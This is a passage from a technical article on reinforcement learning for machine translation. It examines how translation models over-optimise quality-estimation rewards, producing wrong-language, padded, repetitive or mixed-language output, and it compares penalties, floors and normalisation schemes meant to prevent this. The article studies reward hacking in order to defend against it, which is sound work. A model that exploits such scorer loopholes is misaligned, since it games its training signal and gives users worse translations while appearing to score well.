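| Malay | 28% | 26% |

These figures are the rates at which the check would accept a translation in the right language. For Czech, it would flag about 9% of correct sentences, far fewer than the half that the length check removes. One-word headings in English would often fail, so the language check also affects short texts most.

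For over-optimisation, it matters more how often text in the wrong language gets through. Lingua recognised 98% of Russian sentences, so at most 2% of them could pass as Ukrainian. Similarly, at most 5% of Ukrainian source sentences copied into the output could pass as English or Czech. Both rates are well below the one in eight at which an error can start to spread, so the check should be accurate enough for whole sentences in these languages.

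The language identifier Lingua identified only 28% of Malay sentences correctly, so even if all eight candidates were good Malay, it would reject all of them for about 7% of source sentences. If a length check also rejected half of the candidates, about 30% of source sentences would have none left. A translation that passed might also win because it resembled the text that Lingua recognises as Malay. He et al. acknowledge that language identifiers are unreliable for languages with very little text, which are also the languages where training on monolingual text would be most useful.

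Liu and colleagues use the language identifier GlotLID, which covers more than 1,600 languages, and add a second tool for text that mixes languages. Where the languages have different scripts, a developer can instead check which characters the output uses. This would not work for German and English, which share a script. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* sets the reward to zero unless the output is mostly Thai text, with no Chinese characters and little Latin script.

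### Twelve settings

He and colleagues compared RAFT with RAFT+ in twelve settings, which combined three QE models, two translation models and two sets of languages.

The QE models were COMET-QE-DA, COMET-QE-MQM (a version of COMET-QE-DA fine-tuned on MQM ratings) and UniTE-MUP (used without references). The translation models were Llama-2-7B, a general language model trained mostly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a smaller model built for translation between 200 languages.

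The high-resource set covered English–Chinese and English–German in both directions. The low-resource set covered English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech in both directions and had 200,000 sentence pairs for fine-tuning, a tenth as many as the high-resource set. Each model learned all four directions of its set at once, with equal data for each direction.

The main test score was BLEURT on the WMT22 test sets, averaged over the four directions. "Start" in the table is the fine-tuned model before any reward training.

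| Languages and model | QE model used as reward | Start | RAFT | RAFT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource, Llama | COMET-QE-DA | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| High-resource, Llama | COMET-QE-MQM | 67.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| High-resource, Llama | UniTE-MUP | 67.6 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| High-resource, NLLB | COMET-QE-DA | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| High-resource, NLLB | COMET-QE-MQM | 61.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| High-resource, NLLB | UniTE-MUP | 61.2 | 61.0 | 60.5 |
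| Low-resource, Llama | COMET-QE-DA | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| Low-resource, Llama | COMET-QE-MQM | 58.6 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| Low-resource, Llama | UniTE-MUP | 58.6 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| Low-resource, NLLB | COMET-QE-DA | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |
| Low-resource, NLLB | COMET-QE-MQM | 59.4 | 51.9 | 65.6 |
| Low-resource, NLLB | UniTE-MUP | 59.4 | 39.4 | 65.8 |

RAFT+ ended above the starting model in eleven of the twelve settings, and RAFT did so in eight. The penalty mattered most in the three low-resource NLLB settings, where RAFT fell far below the starting model and RAFT+ gained more than 6 points. In the other nine, RAFT+ scored between 0.5 points lower and 3.3 points higher than RAFT, and 0.7 points higher on average.

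chrF supports the penalty more consistently. He and colleagues give chrF scores for the eight settings with a COMET-QE reward, and RAFT+ beats RAFT in all of them, by between 0.5 and 29.1 points. This is useful evidence because chrF cannot share a learned bias with the reward. It also exposes a problem that BLEURT missed. In the low-resource Llama run with COMET-QE-MQM, RAFT raised BLEURT by 2.9 points but lowered chrF from 38.2 to 37.3, while RAFT+ raised chrF to 43.0.

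The choice of QE model could matter more than the penalty. For high-resource NLLB, replacing COMET-QE-DA with COMET-QE-MQM raised plain RAFT's score from 61.7 to 68.9, while adding the penalty with COMET-QE-DA raised it only to 63.1. With low-resource Llama, however, COMET-QE-MQM did 8 points worse than COMET-QE-DA under RAFT, and the penalty recovered less than half of that gap.

In the high-resource NLLB setting with UniTE-MUP, the model trained with RAFT+ ended 0.7 points below its starting score. He et al. suspect that it over-optimised the reward through errors that neither check covers. Nearly all of the loss came from translation into English, where the starting model was already weak. English to Chinese fell by only 0.1 points, and English to German improved slightly. Alternatively, UniTE-MUP may have failed to score the better English candidates highest. Reading the winning candidates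 would help to distinguish the two explanations, because over-optimisation should produce a recognisable error that becomes more common with each round.

### Inside the collapsed runs

The averages for low-resource NLLB conceal very different results across the four directions. These are the scores with COMET-QE-DA as the reward:

| Direction | BLEURT: start | RAFT | RAFT+ | COMET: start | RAFT | RAFT+ |
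|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 |

Under RAFT, three of the four translation directions collapsed and the fourth improved. In the three that collapsed, chrF fell from starting values of 26 to 45 to about 10. He et al. inspected the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors.

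COMET scores would not have revealed this collapse, even though COMET compares translations with a reference. The average COMET score rose in this run and in the two other collapsed runs. For Czech to Ukrainian, the collapsed model even scored higher than the RAFT+ model, 73.8 to 72.0. He and colleagues relied on BLEURT because COMET is closely related to the COMET-QE models, and they suggest that both may score wrong-language text too highly.

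From English into Ukrainian, where training did not collapse, RAFT scored 1.0 to 1.4 BLEURT points higher than RAFT+ with each of the three QE models. RAFT also scored higher from English into Chinese in all six high-resource settings, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. The penalty therefore seems to lower scores slightly when there is no collapse to prevent.

The narrow length interval could be responsible. The shared model may also have contributed by using more of its capacity for the translation directions that recovered under the penalty. A run with a wider interval would show how much of the harm comes from the length check.

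### What stopping early would have saved

For each run, He et al. tested the checkpoint that had done best on development data, which hides part of the damage from over-optimisation. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT fell while the reward rose in three of the four RAFT runs. In two of those three, BLEURT had risen first, so they could pick a checkpoint from before the decline.

Dong and colleagues had already recommended stopping training early when they introduced RAFT. In their tests on a general language model, a gold reward like that of Gao and colleagues rose at first and then fell, usually once the training reward had levelled off or was rising much more slowly.

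In the third declining RAFT run, BLEURT fell from the beginning, so the best choice would have been to keep the starting model. Comparing RAFT+ with the starting model also gives a fairer measure of what the penalty achieved for low-resource NLLB. RAFT+ scored 14 to 26 points higher than RAFT, but a developer with reliable development scores would have rejected RAFT and kept the starting model, which scored 59.4. RAFT+ beat the starting model by 6.2 to 6.5 points, which is still substantial. A developer who relied on COMET would have had no reason to reject RAFT, because COMET rose in all three runs.

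With RAFT+, BLEURT rose steadily in all four COMET-QE-DA runs. The reward grew more slowly than under RAFT, and in one run it fell. One would expect this if some of the starting model's highest-scoring outputs were errors, since removing them would lower the average reward and improve the translations.

### The human comparison

Automatic scores can mislead here because the available metrics and QE models are trained mostly on the same WMT ratings. He et al. therefore had professional translators compare translations from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English. For each test sentence, the translators saw the output of the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B before and after RAFT+ training, and chose the better translation or neither.

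They judged RAFT+ better or equal in 92.5% of cases from English into Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese into English. A poster by He and colleagues breaks these figures down, and most of the cases are ties:

| Direction | RAFT+ better | Tie | Start better |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 24.1% | 68.4% | 7.5% |
| Chinese to English | 31.4% | 55.9% | 12.5% |

When the translators had a preference, they chose RAFT+ about three times as often as the starting model for translations into Chinese, and two and a half times as often for translations into English. Yet BLEURT scores for translations into Chinese had barely changed, with the three RAFT+ versions of Llama scoring between 0.3 points below and 0.7 points above the starting model.

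This is good evidence that training on a QE reward can improve translations, but little evidence about the penalty's effect. The translators did not see output from plain RAFT, which had also raised Llama's average BLEURT on the high-resource languages by about 2 to 3 points. They also did not assess Ukrainian or Czech, where the collapses occurred. A human comparison of RAFT with RAFT+ on those languages would test the penalty directly.

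### A test of the language check alone

RAFT+ adds both checks at once, so we cannot tell from the twelve settings how much each contributes. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) tested a language check by itself. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, to translate from English into Chinese. The reward combined BLEURT with TRank, an automatic readability score.

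The model could get a better readability score by not writing Chinese, and training raised the share of test sentences for which it produced non-Chinese text from 14.7% to 68.7%. Ichihara and colleagues then repeated the training with one change. Whenever the language identifier langdetect classified an output as non-Chinese, they replaced the output's TRank score with 10, far worse than their models' usual averages of about −2 to −3.

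| | Start | GRPO | GRPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Chinese output | 14.7% | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| BLEURT | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Preferred to the start by GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.2% | 71.5% |

The penalty undid the damage and also removed most of the wrong-language output that the starting model had produced. The same tool, langdetect, triggered the penalty and counted the errors, so the 1.2% would not include wrong-language text that it missed. Large-scale evasion is unlikely, because BLEURT scores rose, as did the judgements of GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training.

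The readability score, rather than a QE model, pushed the model towards the wrong language, so the experiment does not reproduce the failure that He and colleagues saw. It does show that a penalty on wrong-language output can prevent a severe collapse without a length check, in GRPO as well as in RAFT.

### Limits of the method

The most important limit that He and colleagues acknowledge is that their checks catch only easily recognised errors. A fluent translation with invented content can have a normal length and be in the right language. The QE model may still overrate it, and training can then make such translations more common while the rates of length and language errors stay low.

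Gains also varied by translation direction. With NLLB and COMET-QE-MQM, RAFT+ raised BLEURT by 19.3 points from German into English and 14.5 from Chinese into English, but lowered it slightly in the reverse directions. He et al. suggest that training favoured the directions where the reward could rise fastest. They used the same amount of data for every direction, so they do not know how the method behaves when some languages have much more data than others, as is usual in practice.

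RAFT+ trains only on the model's own output, so it depends on the model already producing good translations. Larger versions of NLLB gained more from it. A 600-million-parameter model trained on 80 million sentence pairs without pretraining did not benefit.

RAFT+ needed little data when the model already had the ability. For the low-resource languages, it improved Llama using about 10,000 source sentences and did markedly better than further fine-tuning on up to 3 million extra sentence pairs. Those pairs came from automatically matched Wikipedia sentences. He and colleagues had filtered them with the same kinds of length and language checks, but suspect they were still of poor quality.

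The penalty was tested thoroughly only with RAFT, which drops flagged candidates from the selection. MRT uses the reward of every candidate, so it needs a finite penalty. With a penalty of 1, it was difficult to get the training to converge.

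## Setting the size and form of the penalty

RAFT only ranks candidates, so once a penalty is large enough to put the flagged translations last, increasing it further has no effect. MRT and GRPO also use the size of each reward, so a penalty can be too small to stop an error from spreading, or so large that it hides the differences between good translations.

### The break-even point

In the whisky example, COMET-QE-DA scored the version with invented drinking tips 2.76 points above the correct translation, and the German version 1.74 points above it. Subtracting a penalty P puts a faulty translation behind a good one only if P is larger than this gap:

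P > r(x, faulty) − r(x, good)

| P | Correct translation | With drinking tips | In German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 5.60 | 4.58 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 4.60 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 3.60 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 2.60 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2.84 | 1.60 | 0.58 |

With P = 1, both faulty outputs stay ahead. The German version falls behind at P = 2 and the padded one at P = 3.

For MRT, falling behind the correct translation may not be enough. The gradient of MRT's expected reward pushes each candidate's log-probability by an amount proportional to

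Q(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward under Q. A candidate therefore becomes more likely whenever its reward is above the average. If the three whisky translations made up a group with equal weights, the average at P = 3 would be 2.34. The padded version, at 2.60, would still be above it, because the German version pulls the average down. P would have to exceed 3.78 to push both faulty outputs down. In a group with only one flagged candidate, P has to exceed the gap between that candidate's score and the weighted mean of the others.

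The gap varies from sentence to sentence, but a developer can measure it. For each flagged candidate in a sample, the developer takes its score minus the mean score of the unflagged candidates for the same source, then sets P above nearly all of these differences. Repeating the measurement during training would be wise, since training favours the outputs that the scorer overrates most. If the reward scale is bounded, setting P above its full range puts every flagged output below every unflagged one. MetricX rewards run from −25 to 0, so any P above 25 is enough.

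In MRT, a very large penalty obscures small differences between the other candidates. With eight equally weighted candidates, a penalty of 100 on one of them lowers the average score by 12.5. The other seven then score about 12.5 points above the average, so MRT raises the probability of all of them by similar amounts, even when their scores differ by a point or two.

With a penalty of 1, He and colleagues could not get MRT to converge stably when training NLLB on the high-resource languages with COMET-QE-MQM as the reward. They set the exponent α to 0.005, which makes Q almost uniform, so a candidate a billion times as probable as another gets only about 11% more weight. Without the penalty, the reward rose while translation quality fell.

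A penalty of 1 would be too small for the whisky translations, but this is not enough to explain the failed run. The whisky scores came from COMET-QE-DA, and COMET-QE-MQM may overrate faulty translations by different amounts. He et al. also kept most of the other settings from RAFT, which may not suit MRT. Repeating the run with several values of P would show whether the penalty's size was the problem.

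### Why GRPO barely responds to a larger penalty

GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which a large penalty increases. Suppose seven outputs have rewards near −3 and the eighth, which is in the wrong language, gets a fixed low reward, or floor, of −25, as in Liu and colleagues' work. The mean is then −5.75 and the standard deviation 7.28, so the first seven outputs get advantages of about +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. With a floor of −100, the standard deviation grows to 32.1 and the advantages stay the same.

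Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove the general result. In a group of n outputs, no advantage can exceed √(n − 1) in size. As one reward becomes more extreme, its advantage approaches this limit, and all the others approach 1/√(n − 1) with the opposite sign, so the differences between them shrink towards zero.

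To see how much is lost, let the seven good rewards run evenly from −3.3 to −2.7:

| Reward of the flagged output | Its advantage | Best good output | Worst good output | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flagged output in the group | – | +1.50 | −1.50 | 3.00 |
| −3.5 | −1.75 | +1.45 | −0.95 | 2.40 |
| −5 | −2.55 | +0.80 | −0.07 | 0.87 |
| −25 | −2.65 | +0.42 | +0.34 | 0.08 |
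| −100 | −2.65 | +0.39 | +0.37 | 0.02 |

A floor of −5 discourages the flagged output almost as strongly as a floor of −25, and it preserves about ten times as much difference between the seven good outputs. With a floor of −25, training reinforces the best and worst of the seven almost equally.

Li and colleagues measured this effect on saved rewards from a mathematics model. They took 5,000 groups of 16 outputs and shifted one reward at a time, by up to about 113 times the typical standard deviation within a group. The drop from −3 to −25 in the example is similar, at 110 times the standard deviation of the good rewards. A shift of that size reduced the differences between the other advantages to 3.6% of their original values.

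The loss matters only if the differences reflected real quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. If the seven translations are nearly identical, a low floor suppresses scorer noise that GRPO would otherwise amplify, but if one contains a real mistranslation, the model learns almost nothing from the contrast.

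The effect also fades if the penalty works, because only groups with a flagged output lose contrast. If 14.7% of outputs are flagged and errors occur independently, 72% of groups of eight contain at least one. If 1.2% are flagged, 9% of groups do.

False alarms do not fade in the same way. Lingua fails to recognise about 9% of correct Czech sentences. If these failures were independent, even a model that translated perfectly would have a wrongly flagged translation in 53% of groups. RAFT+ leaves such a translation out of training, but GRPO gives it a strongly negative advantage and makes it less likely. The RAFT+ length check, which rejects about half of human translations, would therefore be risky in GRPO, because it would push the model towards a narrow range of lengths even when its translations were already good.

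### Changing how GRPO scales rewards

Even without the division by the standard deviation, the penalty would outweigh the differences between good outputs. With a floor of −25, the flagged output would have an advantage of −19.25, while the best and worst good outputs would still differ by only 0.6. Each update would also grow with the size of the penalty, as in MRT.

*MC-GRPO* (2026) measures rewards from the group's median and scales them by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. One extreme reward barely affects either number. The method was designed for small groups with an occasional unusually high reward. In the example, it would keep the gap between the best and worst good outputs at 3.0, but the flagged output would get an advantage of about −110, so the floor would have to be much closer to the good rewards or the advantage would need a cap.

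Li and colleagues prove that changing the centre alone cannot solve both problems. If a method divides all the distances from a stable centre by the same number, an extreme reward either gets an unlimited advantage or erases the differences between the rest. Their solution compresses the distances first. A distance u from the centre becomes

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

which leaves small distances nearly unchanged and never exceeds κ in size. With κ = 1, the flagged output in the example gets about −2.4 and the gap between the best and worst good outputs is about 1.3. On the saved rewards, this method preserved 52% of the original differences, compared with 3.6% under standard scaling.

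The reward-side change alone raised average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point over the same method without it when training on mathematics problems with a learned reward model. Li and colleagues did not test it on translation or with a deliberate penalty, so its benefit in those settings is still a prediction.

### Subtraction, floors and graded penalties

A developer can subtract P from the scorer's reward, replace the reward with a floor, or make the penalty depend on how serious the error is. These choices differ most when many outputs in a group are faulty.

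With a low floor, GRPO's advantages depend almost entirely on how many outputs are flagged. If k of n outputs get the floor and the others score about the same, the flagged ones have an advantage of −√((n − k)/k) and the others +√(k/(n − k)):

| Flagged outputs in a group of eight | Advantage of flagged outputs | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
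| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO can still recover from a common error when seven of the eight outputs in a group are faulty, because training strongly reinforces the one good translation. If all eight are faulty, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where every answer is correct.

**Subtraction**, by contrast, has no effect on the advantages when every output is flagged, because taking P off all eight rewards also lowers their mean by P. In a group of the two faulty whisky translations, the padded one would get a positive advantage at any value of P. This could help if the scorer ranks milder errors higher, but it could also reinforce the error that the scorer overrates most. Subtraction also requires an estimate of the gap, and P has to change whenever the developer changes the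 scorer or rescales its output.

**A fixed floor** replaces the scorer's reward for a faulty output, so it needs no estimate of how much the scorer overrates that output. The floor must still be lower than the rewards of acceptable translations. A floor of −5 works for a sentence whose good translations score −3, but if the acceptable translations of a harder sentence score −8, the flagged output would rank above them. Using the worst score on the scale as the floor avoids this but erases most of the differences between good translations.

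The developer could instead set the floor slightly below the lowest unflagged reward in each group. In the earlier example, a floor one point below that reward would give the flagged output an advantage of −2.4 and leave a gap of 1.3 between the advantages of the best and worst unflagged outputs. If every output in the group were flagged, all would get the same reward, as with any other floor.

*PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a moderate penalty. It trains a model to translate a sentence and then edit its own draft. The reward is the sum of CometKiwi and either BLEU or chrF++, an extended version of chrF. If an output is highly repetitive or exceeds the token limit, a total reward of −1 replaces this sum. The drafts and edits in the paper's worked example score between about 0.4 and 1.3, so −1 ranks flagged outputs last without being extremely far below the rest. The paper doesn't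 include a version trained without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

**A graded penalty** can help when every output is faulty. If all eight translations are too long, the one with the least padding gets the smallest penalty, and GRPO can move the model towards shorter output. A floor cannot do this because it gives the same score for ten extra words as for two hundred.

The break-even condition then applies at every level of severity. The five drinking tips raised the whisky translation's score by 2.76. If each tip added the same amount, the penalty would have to exceed 0.55 per tip. At a lower rate, adding another tip would still increase the net reward, however long the translation already was. If a penalty starts only beyond a generous length limit, padding below that limit also still increases the net reward.

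A developer can combine a graded penalty with a floor, for example by using the graded penalty for length and the floor for text entirely in the wrong language. Grading suits length because a translation can be slightly too long, but when the user asked for Chinese, there is little reason to prefer one complete translation into Korean over another.

### When one reward dominates

A penalty is one of several quantities that may go into the total reward, and the same scaling problem can arise between any of them. Ichihara and colleagues studied it in their work on MO-GRPO, a version of GRPO for multiple rewards. They prove that when a developer adds several rewards together, the correlation between reward i and the GRPO advantage in a very large group is

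(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, σ that of the total, and Xᵢ the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to σᵢ/σ. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a total standard deviation of √26, or 5.1, so their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Training then follows the second reward almost exclusively, even if the developer considers both equally important.

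The floor of −25 in GRPO is an extreme case. Almost all of the variation in the group of eight comes from the penalty, so the correlation between the scorer's own ratings and the advantage is only about 0.03.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A = Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean(rᵢ)) / std(rᵢ)

Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the total advantage. Multiplying one reward by 10 has no effect, so there is no need to match the scales by hand.

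In one English–Chinese experiment, BLEURT and the readability score TRank had very different scales. On the test set, BLEURT scores for Llama's translations had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.10, depending on text type. TRank's standard deviation was 11 to 24 times as large in the three text types for which both figures are available. These figures measure variation between different sentences rather than between candidate translations of the same sentence, but they suggest why GRPO optimised readability to the detriment of translation quality.

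### Normalisation compared with a language penalty

The earlier comparison of GRPO with and without a language penalty was part of a larger test that also covered MO-GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Win rates are measured against the starting model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Non-Chinese output | BLEURT | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
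| Starting model | 14.7% | 0.69 | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 0.62 | 33.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 0.60 | 28.3% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.71 | 71.7% |
| GRPO with penalty | 1.2% | 0.70 | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO with penalty | 1.2% | 0.70 | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO with penalty | 0.6% | 0.71 | 74.0% |

GPT-4o-mini rated normalisation alone as highly as the penalty, although normalisation left more non-Chinese output. Dr. GRPO collapsed like GRPO, which fits the theory, because each reward's share of the total is the same whether or not the total is divided by a single number.

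Using both remedies produced the best figures, but only by a small margin. With about 1,000 test segments, a win rate near 72% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between 71.5% and 74.0% could be due to chance. Ichihara and colleagues did no human evaluation, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

The percentages of non-Chinese output also need care, because Ichihara and colleagues set 100% at 851, the number of reference translations that langdetect recognised as Chinese. The test set has 997 segments, so if they checked all the references, langdetect missed about 15% of them. Training may therefore also have penalised many correct translations.

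Their penalty may have tolerated such mistakes because it replaced only the readability score. If langdetect rejected all eight candidates for a source sentence, they all received the same readability reward, and BLEURT alone determined their advantages. A floor on the total reward would have made every advantage zero. With MO-GRPO, limiting the penalty to readability also helps when one output in a group is flagged. The penalty erases the readability differences between the others, but BLEURT can still distinguish them because it is normalised separately.

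Experiments on translation into Japanese give further evidence for normalisation without a penalty. In one example, the GRPO-trained Llama paraphrased the source in simple English. This output scored 0.99 for Japanese readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, while MO-GRPO's Japanese translation of the same source scored 0.40 and 0.69. Across the test set, GRPO's win rate against the starting model was 35.6% and MO-GRPO's was 68.8%. Two other small models also had higher win rates with MO-GRPO.

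Larger groups made GRPO's imbalance worse. With Sarashina, a small Japanese language model, BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.64 as the group grew from two samples to six, while readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87. Under MO-GRPO, both stayed nearly constant. Scaling the rewards with fixed means and standard deviations from older test data also avoided the problem, so normalising each group separately may not be essential. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, GRPO improved readability without lowering BLEURT.

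Normalisation helped in these experiments because BLEURT, which compared the output with a reference, gave wrong-language text lower scores. Once BLEURT had enough influence, switching language no longer raised the reward. If the only reward is a QE model that overrates wrong-language text, normalisation has no other reward to balance against it, and adding a second QE model with the same weakness would not help. In those cases, the developer still needs to detect wrong-language output and penalise it.

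The size of the penalty cancels out if a developer treats it as a separate reward and normalises it like the others. When four of eight outputs are flagged, each flagged output gets −1 from the penalty, whether P is 1 or 1,000. If one of them has a quality score 1.5 standard deviations above the group mean, its total advantage is +0.5 and training makes it more likely. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, raises the same objection to normalising a safety reward alongside four others, because an agent that breaks a safety rule could more than offset the penalty by doing better on the task.

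Subtracting the penalty after normalisation would preserve its size. Another option is to make the quality reward conditional on passing the checks. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared a conditional reward with changing a reward's weight, using a mathematics model rewarded for correct answers and for staying within a length limit. The model learned to keep its answers short much faster than to get them right. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

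They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With each reward normalised separately, accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The condition made correctness the priority, as they intended. A floor on the total reward sets a similar priority in translation, because the quality score counts only if the output passes the checks.

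## Detecting repetition, omissions, additions and mixed languages

Length and language checks can miss a translation that repeats a phrase, replaces a clause with an invented one, or leaves a few source words untranslated. Repetition is the easiest to detect because a program can count repeated words without comparing meanings. The other errors require comparing the translation with the source or checking individual words.

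### Repetition

Tencent found that its models tended to repeat themselves in the later stages of reinforcement learning, which can make training collapse, according to the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*. So Tencent added a repetition penalty to the reward, both for the main model and for a second model that merges several candidate translations into one. Tencent does not define repetition or give the size of the penalty in its description of the reward.

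PEGRL sets the token limit at 512 and gives longer outputs the reward of −1 described earlier. Shen and colleagues intend the same reward for excessive repetition, but their formula includes only the token limit. This limit catches an endless loop, but not a phrase that appears twice. A separate rule gives an edit no reward if the model returns its draft unchanged and the draft's estimated quality is below 0.95.

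*SimPOTrans* (Tan, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) uses a graded penalty for repetition in simultaneous speech translation, where a model translates while the speaker is still talking. Tan, Ouchi and Sakti found that the most frequent error in this training was repeating the previous piece of output. For each piece, they calculate the share of its word sequences that also occur in the piece before. Any share above 0.65 counts as excess. They average the excess over all neighbouring pairs, multiply it by 0.05 and subtract the result from the reward, which is mainly an xCOMET score between 0 and 1.

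The resulting penalty is tiny. If a translation has five pieces and one exactly repeats the one before it, the excess is 0.35 for one pair out of four, and the penalty is 0.004. If every piece repeated the one before it, the penalty would be 0.0175. A penalty of this size mainly separates candidates with almost equal xCOMET scores, although GRPO can turn such small differences into large advantages. In an ablation, which compares results with parts of the reward removed, Tan and colleagues found that the penalty improved quality more consistently than a reward for following the source's word order, and that using both worked best. They measured translation quality and delay, so the ablation does not show how much repetition the penalty removed.

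The length of the sequences that a program counts determines which repetitions it can find. Ye and colleagues penalise repetition in the reasoning that their model writes before it translates:

repetition = 1 − (number of different 20-token sequences) / (number of all 20-token sequences)

A single token repeated 100 times scores 0.99. A 40-token passage written twice scores 0.34, but a 15-token sentence written twice scores 0, because no 20-token sequence occurs more than once. Sequences of 20 tokens may suit long reasoning, but a check on translations needs shorter ones.

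Shorter sequences cause false alarms because a song or legal text may repeat a phrase on purpose. One solution is to compare the translation with its source. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) uses a rule from earlier research that counts how often the most frequent four-word sequence appears in each text and flags the translation if its count exceeds the source's by a threshold of 2. A complete translation written out twice would normally exceed the source's count by only 1, so this rule would miss the trick of repeating a translation to imitate a reference, but a length check would catch it.

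None of these checks compares the outputs for different sentences. When Ye and colleagues trained a model with GRPO without first showing it examples of reasoning, three stock sentences came to make up about 73% of its reasoning for Chinese-to-English translation. This happened with and without a KL term. Each stock sentence, like the hotel review in Yan and colleagues' BLEURT run, contains no internal repetition, so detecting it requires counting identical outputs across the whole batch.

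### Rewarding coverage of the source

A program can detect omissions and additions by matching the words of the translation with those of the source. Unmatched source words may have been omitted, and unmatched words in the translation may have been added. Liu and colleagues built this matching, known as word alignment, into their WALAR reward, which they tested mainly on translation involving low-resource languages.

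A multilingual language model, BGE-M3, first converts each word into a vector that represents its meaning in context. The program compares every source word with every translated word and keeps the pairs whose similarity passes a threshold in both directions. If the source has m words, the translation has n and the program finds A pairs, then

precision = A/n, recall = A/m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2A/(m + n)

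Invented content increases n without adding pairs, which lowers precision. An omission removes pairs, which lowers recall. For the German sentence "Der Zug kommt heute später", suppose the program pairs each German word with its English equivalent and leaves "is" and any invented words unpaired:

| Output | Words | Pairs | F1 | F1 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train is coming later today. | 6 | 5 | 0.91 | 18.2 |
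| The train is coming today. | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 16.0 |
| The train is coming later today because of heavy snow. | 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 13.3 |
| The Zug kommt later today. | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| Der Zug kommt heute später. | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

The last column matters because WALAR multiplies F1 by 20 before adding it to the MetricX score. Leaving out "later" lowers the total by 2.2 points, and inventing the snow lowers it by 4.9. MetricX often deducts only 2 or 3 points for a serious fault, so the alignment score can change which candidate scores highest.

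The table also shows a new loophole. Copying the source gives a perfect alignment, and so does the mixture of English and German in the fourth row, which scores 1.8 points higher than the correct translation. A language check easily rejects the full copy, but in preliminary experiments Liu and colleagues found that GlotLID, their language identifier, could not reliably detect mixed text.

They therefore added MaskLID, a tool for finding passages in another language, which removes them before GlotLID checks the language and the program calculates the alignment score. In the example, "The Zug kommt later today" becomes "The later today", which has three words and three pairs. Its F1 drops to 0.75, below the correct translation's 0.91.

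With y′ for the translation after this masking, the full reward is

r(x, y) = −25 if the output is in the wrong language, and MetricX(x, y) + 20 × F1(x, y′) otherwise

By itself, masking makes the language check easier to pass, because GlotLID no longer has to judge the foreign words. The deterrent against copying a few words is the lower alignment score, while the floor of −25 deters answers wholly in another language. (The paper's formula for the language check uses the unmasked text, but its description of the procedure uses the masked text.)

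### What each part of the reward contributed

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual language model, with three versions of the reward. They tested it on FLORES-101, a set of sentences that people translated into 101 languages, in 1,414 language directions. Each direction was from or into one of seven languages: English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. The metrics included xCOMET and spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits all languages into word pieces in the same way. They gave wrong-language outputs the lowest possible xCOMET score.

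| Reward | Wrong language | Mean length in tokens | spBLEU from / into the seven | xCOMET from / into the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 / 18.81 | 65.73 / 69.46 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 / 3.27 | 0.01 / 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 / 13.71 | 70.84 / 72.95 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 / 20.87 | 70.25 / 72.43 |
| Human references | 0.00% | 62 | – | – |

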